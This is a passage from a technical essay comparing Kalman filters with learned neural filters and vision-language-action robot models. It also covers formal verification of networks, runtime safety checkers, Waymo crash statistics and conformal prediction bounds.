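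In one of their tests, the predictions stayed close to the filter's when the distribution of the measurement matrices changed. This is encouraging, but similar outputs don't prove that the network runs the same algorithm, or that its predictions will stay close to the filter's under other changes. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves an error bound for predicting the expected next state, but for simplified transformers with linear attention.

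All these experiments used conditions that a household robot lacks. The networks' inputs were short lists of numbers from thousands of simulated systems, and their training targets were measurements or true states. A VLA receives camera images and is trained mainly to output actions.

### When the filter's own models are wrong

Another objection is that the classical guarantee is worth little if its assumptions are false, and that a network may then be more accurate. For example, when Balim and colleagues made the noise correlated over time, their transformer beat a Kalman filter that treated the noise as independent.

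Liu, Walker and Jain (2026), in *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, ran a broader comparison on five simulated nonlinear systems. They trained six types of network with about 100,000 weights each and gave the classical filters the true equations and noise parameters. The best networks were from the Mamba family, which carries a fixed-size internal state from step to step, much as a filter does.

The most one-sided result was for a small drone flying in a vertical plane, where the EKF's typical error was about one twentieth of the best network's. The classical filters were also slightly more accurate on a chaotic weather-like system and on a chain of pendulums. For an object falling through the atmosphere, the best network's error was 0.631, against 0.626 for the unscented filter and 5.29 for the EKF. The networks were more accurate at tracking a target when the sensor measured only its direction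 and the distance had to be inferred. The best network's error on that task was 168, against 181 for the unscented filter and 309 for the EKF.

The filters had correct models in that task too, so the EKF lost because of its approximations. Tuning may also have contributed, since Greenberg and colleagues found that the true noise values are often not the best settings for such a filter. These error figures exclude runs with extreme failures, which Liu and colleagues report separately, but a robot's safety depends on those runs.

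The drone result also shows how much such rankings depend on the set-up. Balim and colleagues simulated drones with the same equations, and their transformer clearly beat the EKF. But they drew a new mass, size and inertia for each drone and scored predictions of the next measurement, whereas Liu and colleagues scored the estimated state.

An engineer who needs the lowest average error may therefore be right to choose a network, especially when good models are unavailable. But a network can be accurate without indicating how large its errors are likely to be. Liu and colleagues' networks output estimates without uncertainties, and the study didn't test calibration (whether stated uncertainties match actual errors). A Kalman filter that wrongly assumes independent noise is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but its innovations become correlated over time, so a standard test can expose the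 fault. An engineer could run the same test on Balim and colleagues' transformer, because it predicts measurements. But the transformer doesn't indicate how large each prediction error should be.

### Learned filters that keep the state

Another reply is that engineers can use learning without giving up the premises. KalmanNet, which Guy Revach and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the declared state, the motion and measurement formulas and the innovation. It uses a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, only to compute the gain. The method doesn't need values for Q and R, but without them it has no innovation covariance S, so engineers can't run the standard NIS check. Several successors, including Split-KalmanNet, Recursive KalmanNet and Bayesian KalmanNet, also learn covariances.

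When a network learns the gain directly, the estimate can be less certain after a measurement than before it. Suppose the predicted variance and the sensor's variance are both 1. With a gain of k, the standard formula gives a new variance of 1 − 2k + 2k². The best gain, 0.5, halves the variance, but if the network outputs a gain of 2, the variance rises to 5.

Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, published a method in September 2026 that rules this out. It leaves the EKF's predict step alone. In the update step, a recurrent network corrects two matrices: C, the covariance between the state and the measurement, and L, a triangular matrix whose product with its own transpose is the measurement noise covariance. The filter then computes

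- innovation covariance: S = Cᵀ P̄⁻¹ C + L Lᵀ
- gain: K = C S⁻¹.

If the network's corrections are zero, these are the ordinary EKF formulas. Whatever corrections it outputs, P̄, C and S form a valid joint covariance of the state and the measurement. The name comes from the Schur complement, the matrix expression that ensures this. Kim and colleagues prove that a measurement then never increases the reported uncertainty. They also prove that the number of predicted standard deviations an innovation can move the estimate is at most the square root of its NIS, so an innovation with an NIS of 9 can move it by at most three.

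Their calibration experiment simulated a wheeled robot that measures the distance and direction to three beacons. Every filter assumed that the process noise and measurement noise were independent, but the simulation correlated them. The team trained the networks on 128 runs of 50 steps, with the squared error of the estimated state as the only loss. They then computed the NIS on 1,500 test runs, using only the two measurement directions that the shared noise affects. A correct filter's NIS should average 2.

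The team also tested fault detection by adding the same error, roughly 15 to 19 degrees, to all three direction readings in about one step in ten. Each filter rejected any measurement whose full NIS exceeded the 99% threshold.

| Filter | Average NIS without faults (ideal: 2) | Faults caught | Rejections that were real faults | Healthy readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 1.945 | 93.7% | 80.8% | 2.5% |
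| Tuned EKF | 1.493 | 83.9% | 71.3% | 3.8% |
| EKF with learned gain correction | 1.419 | 81.4% | 52.3% | 8.3% |
| Same network without the Schur constraint | 1.330 | 69.2% | 53.4% | 6.8% |

The tuned EKF overestimated its uncertainty in these two directions, so its 95% limit contained 98.1% of the innovations, compared with 95.4% for the Schur-Neural KF. The constraint seems to account for much of this improvement, because the version without it had the same number of weights and the worst calibration of all. The Schur-Neural KF was well calibrated even though training rewarded only accuracy, which can distort a filter's reported covariance, as the radar experiments on trained noise values showed.

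The constraint also made training more reliable. In a second simulation, with two radars tracking a vehicle, all 108 training runs succeeded with the constraint, but 42 failed numerically without it. The successful runs were about equally accurate with or without the constraint, and their error was about 11% lower than the tuned EKF's. With only 30 training trajectories, the advantage over the EKF shrank to under 2%.

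These results don't provide a new guarantee of consistency, because the theorems ensure that the covariances are compatible with each other but not that they match the real errors. If the network made L far too small, the filter would be overconfident and still satisfy every theorem in the paper. Even the best filter rejected 2.5% of healthy readings, although a 99% threshold should reject 1%. Missed faults probably contributed, since they corrupt the estimate and make later readings look wrong. All the tests were in simulation, with the same kind of model error in training and testing.

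### Designs in the middle

Other designs put the network in front of a classical estimator or build the estimator into the training. The table sorts them by the five premises.

| Design | State | Models | Noise | Update rule | Predicted measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned front end, classical back end | Declared | Fixed | Assumed for the network's errors | Derived | Yes |
| Differentiable filter | Declared | Fixed or learned | Usually learned | Derived | Yes |
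| Schur-Neural KF | Declared | Fixed | Stated, then corrected by a network | Derived from the corrected covariances | Yes |
| KalmanNet | Declared | Fixed | None | Learned gain | Yes, without a variance |
| Racing controller with learned costs | Declared, but with no uncertainty | Fixed for the car | None | Learned memory for the track | No |
| Image-to-action network | None | None | None | Learned | No |

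With a *learned front end*, an ordinary filter treats the network's distance estimate as a sensor reading. The weak point is the filter's noise model, which assumes independent errors, whereas a network given nearly the same image again will repeat nearly the same error.

Suppose the robot is parked, its filter has no process noise, and the network's distance errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres across scenes. After 100 readings, the filter reports a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the error was the same each time, the true standard deviation is still 10 centimetres, so the average NEES is about 100 instead of 1. Every reading after the first matches the prediction almost exactly, so the NIS is close to zero. That normally means a filter is too pessimistic, but here lowering R would make the overconfidence worse.

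Trisovic and colleagues explain why it is hard to find better noise values for camera perception. Small errors mix with occasional large outliers, and both change with viewing angle, lighting and the contents of the scene. In their racing controller, a recurrent network performs part of a filter's function by combining past images of the track, and it can retain what has left the camera's view. However, it provides no covariance for the track and no predicted measurement to check. The optimizer that follows the network still enforces the car's equations of motion and its limits, as long as the track description is right.

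A *differentiable filter* runs the predict and update equations during training and passes the training signal back through them. It can train a front end to output both a distance and its variance, so that the filter gives less weight to a blurred image. The optimized Kalman filter of Greenberg and colleagues is a minimal example that learns only the noise covariances, Q and R. The update rule is still derived rather than learned, and the innovation check is still available, but the optimality theorem applies only if the learned models and noise values are correct. Engineers can at least read these values and test them against data.

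Borrowing a mathematical form from control theory does not ensure that the theory's premises still hold. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that choose each action by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. One version contains a declared state and a model of the motion, and training adjusts its cost weights. This version controlled the landing of a simulated spacecraft, using a model that left out the spacecraft's sloshing fuel. Training on many variations of the slosh cut the worst landing error among 1,000 simulated vehicles by more than two-thirds.

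Another version needs no declared states or dynamics. Vega and colleagues show that it can exactly reproduce any ordinary neural network with one ReLU hidden layer. ReLU replaces each negative number in a list with zero, which gives the closest list with no negative entries. Finding that list is a quadratic program. A solver may find the exact optimum at every step, but that optimum needn't correspond to any estimate of where the robot is.

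### Measured joint positions in VLAs

Most VLAs do contain some declared quantities, because they receive *proprioceptive state*, measurements of the robot's own body such as arm position and gripper opening. An engineer can say what each number measures, but the numbers are inputs and have no covariance. Training determines whether and how the network uses them.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, measured how much this input helps. They trained versions of π0.5 that differed only in whether and how the network received the measured state, then tested them in simulated kitchens. On 45 short tasks with 50 attempts each, the version without measured state succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, and the five versions that received the current state succeeded in 55.7% to 57.7%. The best version, which received the state as part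 of the text prompt, was the only one whose gain had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 percentage points).

The cameras seem to supply most of what these short tasks require, or else the network makes little use of the measurements. Writing the state into the prompt raised success by 7 points for picking up and placing objects, but by less than 1 point for knobs and switches.

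A short history helped more on 20 longer tasks that combined two or three steps. The version without measured state succeeded in 28.4% of attempts. When the state went directly to the part of the network that generates actions, success was 28.2% with the current measurement and 39.0% with the last eight. To test whether the extra input slots alone explained the gain, the team filled all eight with copies of the current measurement. Success was only 30.8%, so the sequence itself carried useful information. It may help partly by indicating the arm's speed, which can't be determined from a single set of positions, but the order of events could also matter.

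Performance eventually fell as raw histories grew to as many as 96 frames, most of all for knobs and switches. A Kalman filter doesn't have this trade-off when its assumptions hold, because its estimate and covariance already summarize the past. Zhao and colleagues ran no tests on physical robots, and most of their comparisons rest on a single training run.

Besides joint measurements, their input included the position and orientation of the robot's base in the room, which a simulator can supply directly. A real mobile robot would have to estimate them, perhaps with a classical localization module. If so, the VLA would receive the estimate without its covariance, so its input would not indicate when the localization had become unreliable.

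A Kalman filter weights each reading by its stated noise, while a VLA learns its weighting from correlations in the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which the learned weighting failed. In one, the model gave the measured state more weight than the camera images, and the robot went on to "complete" a task although the images showed that it had failed. This could happen if, for example, the gripper had closed at the right place and time but the object had slipped out.

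## What can be formally verified about learned decisions

Once training ends, the weights of an image-to-action network are fixed, and the network is a long, fully known formula made of sums, products and a few simple nonlinear functions. Programs called verifiers can prove statements about such a formula regardless of how it was produced, so they can work on the network even though it has no derivation from which a proof could start. How much this helps a robot depends on which statements an engineer can write down and how large the network is.

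Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task. Given a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a property ψ of the output, the verifier must decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

If the corridor robot's network reads the rangefinder, X could be all readings under half a metre, and ψ could be "the wheel speed is zero". A proof covers every reading in X, while a test drive checks them one at a time. Verifiers usually search for a *counterexample*, an input in X that violates the property. They either find one, prove that none exists, or stop without an answer.

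### A verifier at work

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The verifier has to prove a weaker property, that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation finds an interval for each neuron in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it treats the two neurons as independent.

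Splitting the input set at zero solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole set, so the property is proved.

Modern verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which proves that y is at most 1 without splitting the interval. Straight-line bounds can still be too loose. On the same interval, ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5, but the best straight-line bound is 0.75. Splitting the interval at zero brings the bound down to the exact maximum.

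Bounds like these are *sound*, meaning they never "prove" a false property, but *incomplete*, meaning they may leave a true one undecided. *Branch and bound* makes the method complete by repeatedly splitting undecided pieces of the problem until each is proved or yields a counterexample.

The computation needed to verify a ReLU network can grow quickly with the number of neurons, because each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. For any one combination of these states, the network is linear over the inputs that produce it and easy to bound exactly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds let a verifier skip most of them, but how many it can skip depends on the network and the property being verified.

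### ACAS Xu and the growth of the field

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast in every case, as with rejecting outliers, although a proposed counterexample is quick to check.

Katz and colleagues also built a verifier that splits on a neuron only when necessary, and tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype of ACAS Xu consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The networks take the motion of the aircraft and a nearby intruder as input, and advise the aircraft to keep its course or turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had only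 handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 weights each, are now among the smaller tasks in an annual competition for verifiers. The largest network in the 2026 round was an image classifier with 138 million weights (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) reports a test on an aerospace logistics model with 106 million weights. The verifier proved that the model's answer was stable under 5% changes to the input for 4 of 10 sampled problems, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average.

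These results show that a large number of weights doesn't rule out a proof. The difficulty also depends on the size of the input set. If the inputs can vary only slightly, most neurons stay in the same state across all of them, so the verifier doesn't need to split on those neurons. In some of the competition's tasks for the 138-million-weight classifier, only a single pixel changes.

Most such proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a robot's processor rounds every result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the function x/(|x| + 1). It should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. On average, the eight software verifiers tested in the paper, which check the program code including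 its rounding, gave the right verdict on only 11% of 912 test programs and a wrong one on 3%. None of the networks in the test had more than 170,000 weights.

The verifier can also have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one. The second-place tool was written in two months with an AI coding assistant, which makes such checks even more useful.

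### No formula for a pedestrian

An engineer can define "far away" for ACAS Xu as a number of feet, because the network's inputs describe the intruder's position. A camera network's inputs are pixel values, so to prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, the engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Bollig (2026) argues in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anybody who could do it would probably not need a neural network.

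Researchers therefore often prove *local robustness* instead. They take an image that a person has labelled, allow every pixel to change slightly, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. For a 32 by 32 grayscale image, if each of the 1,024 pixels may stay the same or become one level brighter or darker, the proof covers about 10⁴⁸⁸ images.

The images covered by a robustness proof are all nearly identical. A pedestrian who takes one step to the side changes many pixels by much more than one level, so the proof doesn't cover the new image. If the network missed her in the original image, the proof only establishes that it also misses her in the slightly altered copies.

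Networks that output positions need a different property, because a small change in the output is acceptable. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify networks that locate several key points on an object, such as a parked airplane. Their input set contains all blends of a labelled image and several altered copies of it, for instance copies with small local changes. The property limits the errors of all the key points together, because their combined error affects a robot's estimate of the airplane's position. Earlier methods checked each point separately and often failed to prove networks robust when the limits were strict. Luo and Liu's method needs a label with the correct positions, and its guarantee covers only the blends.

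More expressive specifications can describe behaviour over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Temporal logic can express this in one line, but it relies on a labelling function to determine whether a basic statement such as "the conference room is occupied" is true at each moment. If the robot uses a camera to find out, the engineer again needs to define which images show an occupied room.

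Classical image processing has the same difficulty. Suppose a hand-written detector reports a person wherever it finds an upright moving shape of roughly human size. An engineer could prove that the code finds every such shape, but not that every pedestrian produces one. Someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van may not. The Kalman filter's guarantee avoids this difficulty because it applies only after the front end has matched each measurement to an object.

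The classical pipeline has an advantage when a sensor measures the required quantity directly. A rangefinder's reading has a physical relation to distance, so an engineer can write an error model and test it. Replacing a pedestrian-detection network with hand-written image code wouldn't provide such a relation between the image and the presence of a pedestrian.

### A generated camera for a braking car

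For some tasks, an engineer can write the property in terms of the state instead of the image. For example, "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle" depends on distance and speed. Proving this for a car that steers by camera requires knowing which images the camera could produce at each distance. Luo and Liu point out that many studies avoid this requirement by verifying controllers that receive their input from a state-estimation module, and that few studies handle camera images directly.

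One way to include the camera in the analysis is to replace it with an image generator, a second network that turns a state into a picture the camera might take there. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for a controller meant to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway. Their generator took the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that varied the picture, and produced 8-by-16-pixel images. The verifier could then analyse the generator and controller as a single network with four inputs.

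*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the approach to emergency braking. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a network called the perception head uses an image of 32 by 32 pixels to estimate the distance to the obstacle. A second network then chooses how hard to brake, using this estimate and the car's true speed. The property to verify is that the car stops before the distance reaches zero.

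The team divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. For each cell, the procedure first simulates 5,000 random starts. If any start ends in a confirmed crash, the cell counts as falsified, even if other starts in it are safe.

For each remaining cell, the verifier has to cover every starting state. One cell, for example, spans distances from 42.0 to 42.6 metres and speeds from 15.0 to 15.3 metres per second. The verifier bounds the pixel values the generator could produce for these states, then the distances the perception head could estimate from those pixels, and then the resulting brake commands. It uses the equations of motion to turn these into bounds on the next state. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the distance lies between 41.235 and 41.85 metres. The verifier repeats this for up to 238 steps. If the upper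 bound on speed reaches zero while the lower bound on distance is still positive, the cell is verified.

The bounds loosen with every step, so a safe car may appear able to crash. The procedure then tightens the bounds, divides the cell into smaller ones, or analyses several steps together. It can also work backwards from the crash, by overestimating the set of states from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the remaining time and checking that the cell's trajectories never enter that set.

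The table compares the results with an earlier method by Feiyang Cai and colleagues, who had introduced the benchmark in 2025.

| Images and method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

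On the grayscale version, the new procedure resolved every cell, and backward analysis accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells. The first 80% of cells took about 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% about 880. On colour images, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells. The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells and estimated that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

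In the model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, and even without braking it slows by 2.53. A calculation with the model's constants shows that in about 32% of the starting states, the car is too close to stop however hard it brakes, so most of the falsified cells don't reflect a fault in the network. In about 38%, the car would stop in time without braking. The network's commands therefore decide the outcome in only about 30% of the starting states, which are also the states where a proof is most useful.

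The colour result depends on a change to the benchmark. The released perception head uses attention, the core operation in transformers, and verifiers still cannot bound attention efficiently. Akinwande and colleagues replaced that head with a convolutional one, which combines neighbouring pixels with fixed weights. They then compared three heads for about 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of cells.

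| Perception head | Weights | Cells verified | GPU time per verified cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 minutes | 0.38 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 minutes | 0.17 m |

The released-size head was more than twice as accurate as the other two but took about twelve times as long per verified cell as the convolutional head, so an engineer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

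All these proofs apply to the image generator, not to a real camera. The grayscale generator varies its images through four noise values between −0.01 and 0.01, which don't correspond to any particular weather or lighting. Its images also differ a lot from the simulator frames it imitates, scoring 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1. The colour generator scores 0.823, and its one source of variation is the height of the sun. But its proof doesn't cover rain, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar street. The colour generator learned from a driving simulator, and no theorem limits how far its images may differ from those of a real camera.

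This condition is harder to check than a filter's noise values. An engineer would have to show that, at every distance, the generator can produce every image a real camera could take.

### Networks a thousand times larger

A household robot's network is far larger than any of these perception heads. The VLA π0.5 has roughly three billion weights, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest head in the braking study, and it relies on attention throughout. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers, but to make verification feasible, their designers had cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each, about 1/40,000 the size of π0.5.

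Memory is an immediate obstacle, because verifiers typically keep the weights and the matrices for the bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. When they divided the whole computation between two processors, peak memory halved, but the bounds became much looser in deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights cut peak memory by 34% to 39% and left the bounds unchanged. This helped less once the verifier started splitting, because the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds then took up the most memory.

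A separate problem is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The braking car has two, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells. Six variables, fewer than the number of joints in many robot arms, would give 10¹² cells. At the grayscale benchmark's average of about six minutes per cell, checking them all would take around 12 million years on one processor. Smarter divisions would reduce the number of cells considerably, but a practical check would need a reduction of many orders of magnitude.

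*Closing the Loop*, a companion paper by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), states that current solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. It concerns controllers that receive the exact state, which is the easier case to verify.

"Verification" also has another meaning in research on VLAs. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), a "verifier" is a trained network with 250 million to one billion weights that scores candidate actions so the robot can carry out the highest-scoring one. This can improve performance, but it proves nothing about the chosen action.

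### Verifying a small checker instead

The main reply is that engineers can check the actions the large network proposes instead of verifying the network itself. They put a small checker between the network and the motors, and if it cannot confirm that an action is safe, a simple fallback controller takes over. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*, and one well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001.

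For the corridor robot, a checker can consist of one inequality. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, τ the time until the next check, a the largest possible acceleration and b the braking that the robot can always achieve. The checker accepts any command from the network as long as

d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the furthest the robot can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 1 metre per second, with checks every tenth of a second and a and b both at 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 0.71 metres, and the robot brakes if the wall is closer than that.

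The proof is short and assumes that the robot can stop in time at the start. If the checker accepts a command, the inequality ensures that the robot can still stop in time at the next check. If the checker rejects the command, the robot brakes at once and still has enough room to stop. Repeating this argument at each step shows that the robot never hits the wall. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds if the network has three billion weights or is replaced every week.

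Car makers use the same reasoning. In 2017, the driver-assistance company Mobileye published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another car subtracts the distance which that car needs to stop, because it cannot stop instantly either:

minimum gap = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

Here u is the speed of the car in front, c is the hardest it might brake, and τ is the response time. If both cars drive at 15 metres per second and τ is half a second, with a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8, the minimum gap is about 26 metres. The rule covers every manoeuvre by the car in front that stays within these limits. The onboard validation layer in Waymo's driverless taxis also checks a large network's output.

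A checker can be a small neural network, because verifiers can handle networks of that size. The "neural certificates" for control systems in Ladner and colleagues' benchmarks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and at most six inputs.

The fallback has to be safe as well. Braking is safe in an empty corridor, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a robot arm that stops while pouring hot water will keep pouring. A checker also enforces only the rules it contains, so it can keep the robot away from the wall without ensuring that the robot delivers the parcel to the right door.

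### The checker needs a state estimate too

The checker needs values for d and v in the inequality, and the proof does not guarantee that those values are correct. Suppose the corridor ends in a glass wall 0.6 metres ahead, and the laser passes through it and hits a bookcase 5 metres further on. The checker receives a distance of 5.6 metres and accepts full speed. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the robot hits the glass. The proofs about ACAS Xu depend on their inputs in the same way, because the network can only give the right advice if the intruder is where the sensors report it to be.

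The checker's source of information therefore matters as much as its rules. If the checker takes the distance from the large network's own intermediate output, a single perception error can cause both to fail. A separate sensor with a classical estimator is better, but the estimator still depends on the conditions of the earlier proofs, including correct noise values and correct matches. Sensors directly measure an arm's joint speeds and motor currents, so checks on these are easier to support than rules about people, glass or hot liquids, which depend on perception.

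An engineer can include the estimation error in the proof. If the estimated distance is never more than e metres too long, subtracting e from it before the check restores the guarantee. If e is 0.5 metres, the corridor robot has to start braking at an estimated distance of 1.21 metres instead of 0.71. A larger e protects against larger errors but causes more unnecessary stops.

This narrows the question about a network with billions of weights to how often its distance estimate is more than e metres too long. A learned failure detector could trigger the fallback when the estimate is unreliable, but engineers would then also have to count the failures it misses. For a camera network in a real building, no proof about the weights gives either rate. Engineers have to estimate both from test data, which gives a probability instead of a certainty.

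## What testing and statistics can guarantee

An engineer can run the robot and count how often a camera network overestimates a distance by more than e metres. This requires test situations that represent the ones the robot will meet in service, and these are harder to collect than they may seem.

### Failure-free runs

The building manager in the first section could conclude from 300 clean runs that fewer than one service run in a hundred would exceed the error limit. A robot that fails in 1% of runs has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of completing 300 independent runs without a failure, and a higher failure rate makes this even less likely.

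A robot with failure rate p completes n runs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. After n clean runs, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. One failure in n runs raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

This takes a lot of testing when failures are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much self-driving cars would need. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

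### The largest driverless record

Ten years later, one fleet has almost covered that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, well above the 200 million that Axios reported in August. But these miles include at least one fatal crash. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025 and fell, and an oncoming car then hit the rider, who died. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and one fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The company acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

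Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its cars with human drivers on less rare outcomes. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Its figures imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes are independent, 3 events in n miles give an upper limit of 7.8/n, so Waymo's rate is below 0.029 per million miles with 95% confidence, less than a seventh of the human rate. For crashes with any injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

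Waymo compiled this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made a separate one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers counted 64 crashes. This is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and injury crashes were down by 81%. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

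Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two criticisms of Waymo's figures. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate statistics can play down unusual cases. Other critics say the average human drives an older car, so the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Emergency braking explains only part of the result, because it mainly prevents rear-end collisions, and Waymo also had only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected at the human rate. Waymo also cites an insurance study, still under peer review, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021.

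Koopman's objection is harder to answer, because a low average rate is weak evidence of safety in unusual conditions. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway service to correct how its cars handled construction sites. The crash count in Phoenix had not revealed the problem, since federal data showed no Waymo crash there related to freeway construction.

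### After a software update

Strictly, a software update resets n to zero, because the old miles came from a different system. Waymo still pools the miles from all its software releases, explaining that smaller groups would give less statistical power.

A single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before the 3/n rule put its serious-crash rate below the human one. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would cover that distance in less than four weeks if every car ran the same release. Showing the same for deaths, using the human death rate from Kalra and Paddock, would take well over a year, and few releases are likely to stay in service that long.

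Anyone who applies the pooled record to the next release therefore assumes that it is no worse than its predecessors. Waymo supports this assumption with a *safety case*, a structured argument with test results that it assesses before each release. Part of the evidence comes from simulation. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. How well such results predict performance on the road depends on the simulator's accuracy.

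### A bound from 99 errors

Counting failures gives a failure rate for an error limit chosen in advance. With *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the engineer instead chooses the rate and the method finds the limit. Suppose the corridor robot's network estimates the distance to the end wall, and the engineer wants an error bound that holds 90% of the time.

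1. Pick 99 situations at random from those the robot will meet, leaving out any that the network trained on.
2. Measure the true distance in each and compute the size of the network's error.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest, say 32 centimetres, as the bound.
5. In service, report every estimate plus or minus 32 centimetres, so that 13.7 metres becomes "between 13.38 and 14.02".

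This can be proved by ranking the error in the next situation together with the 99 calibration errors. If all 100 situations arose in the same way, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It stays within the bound if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. With n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the calibration error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

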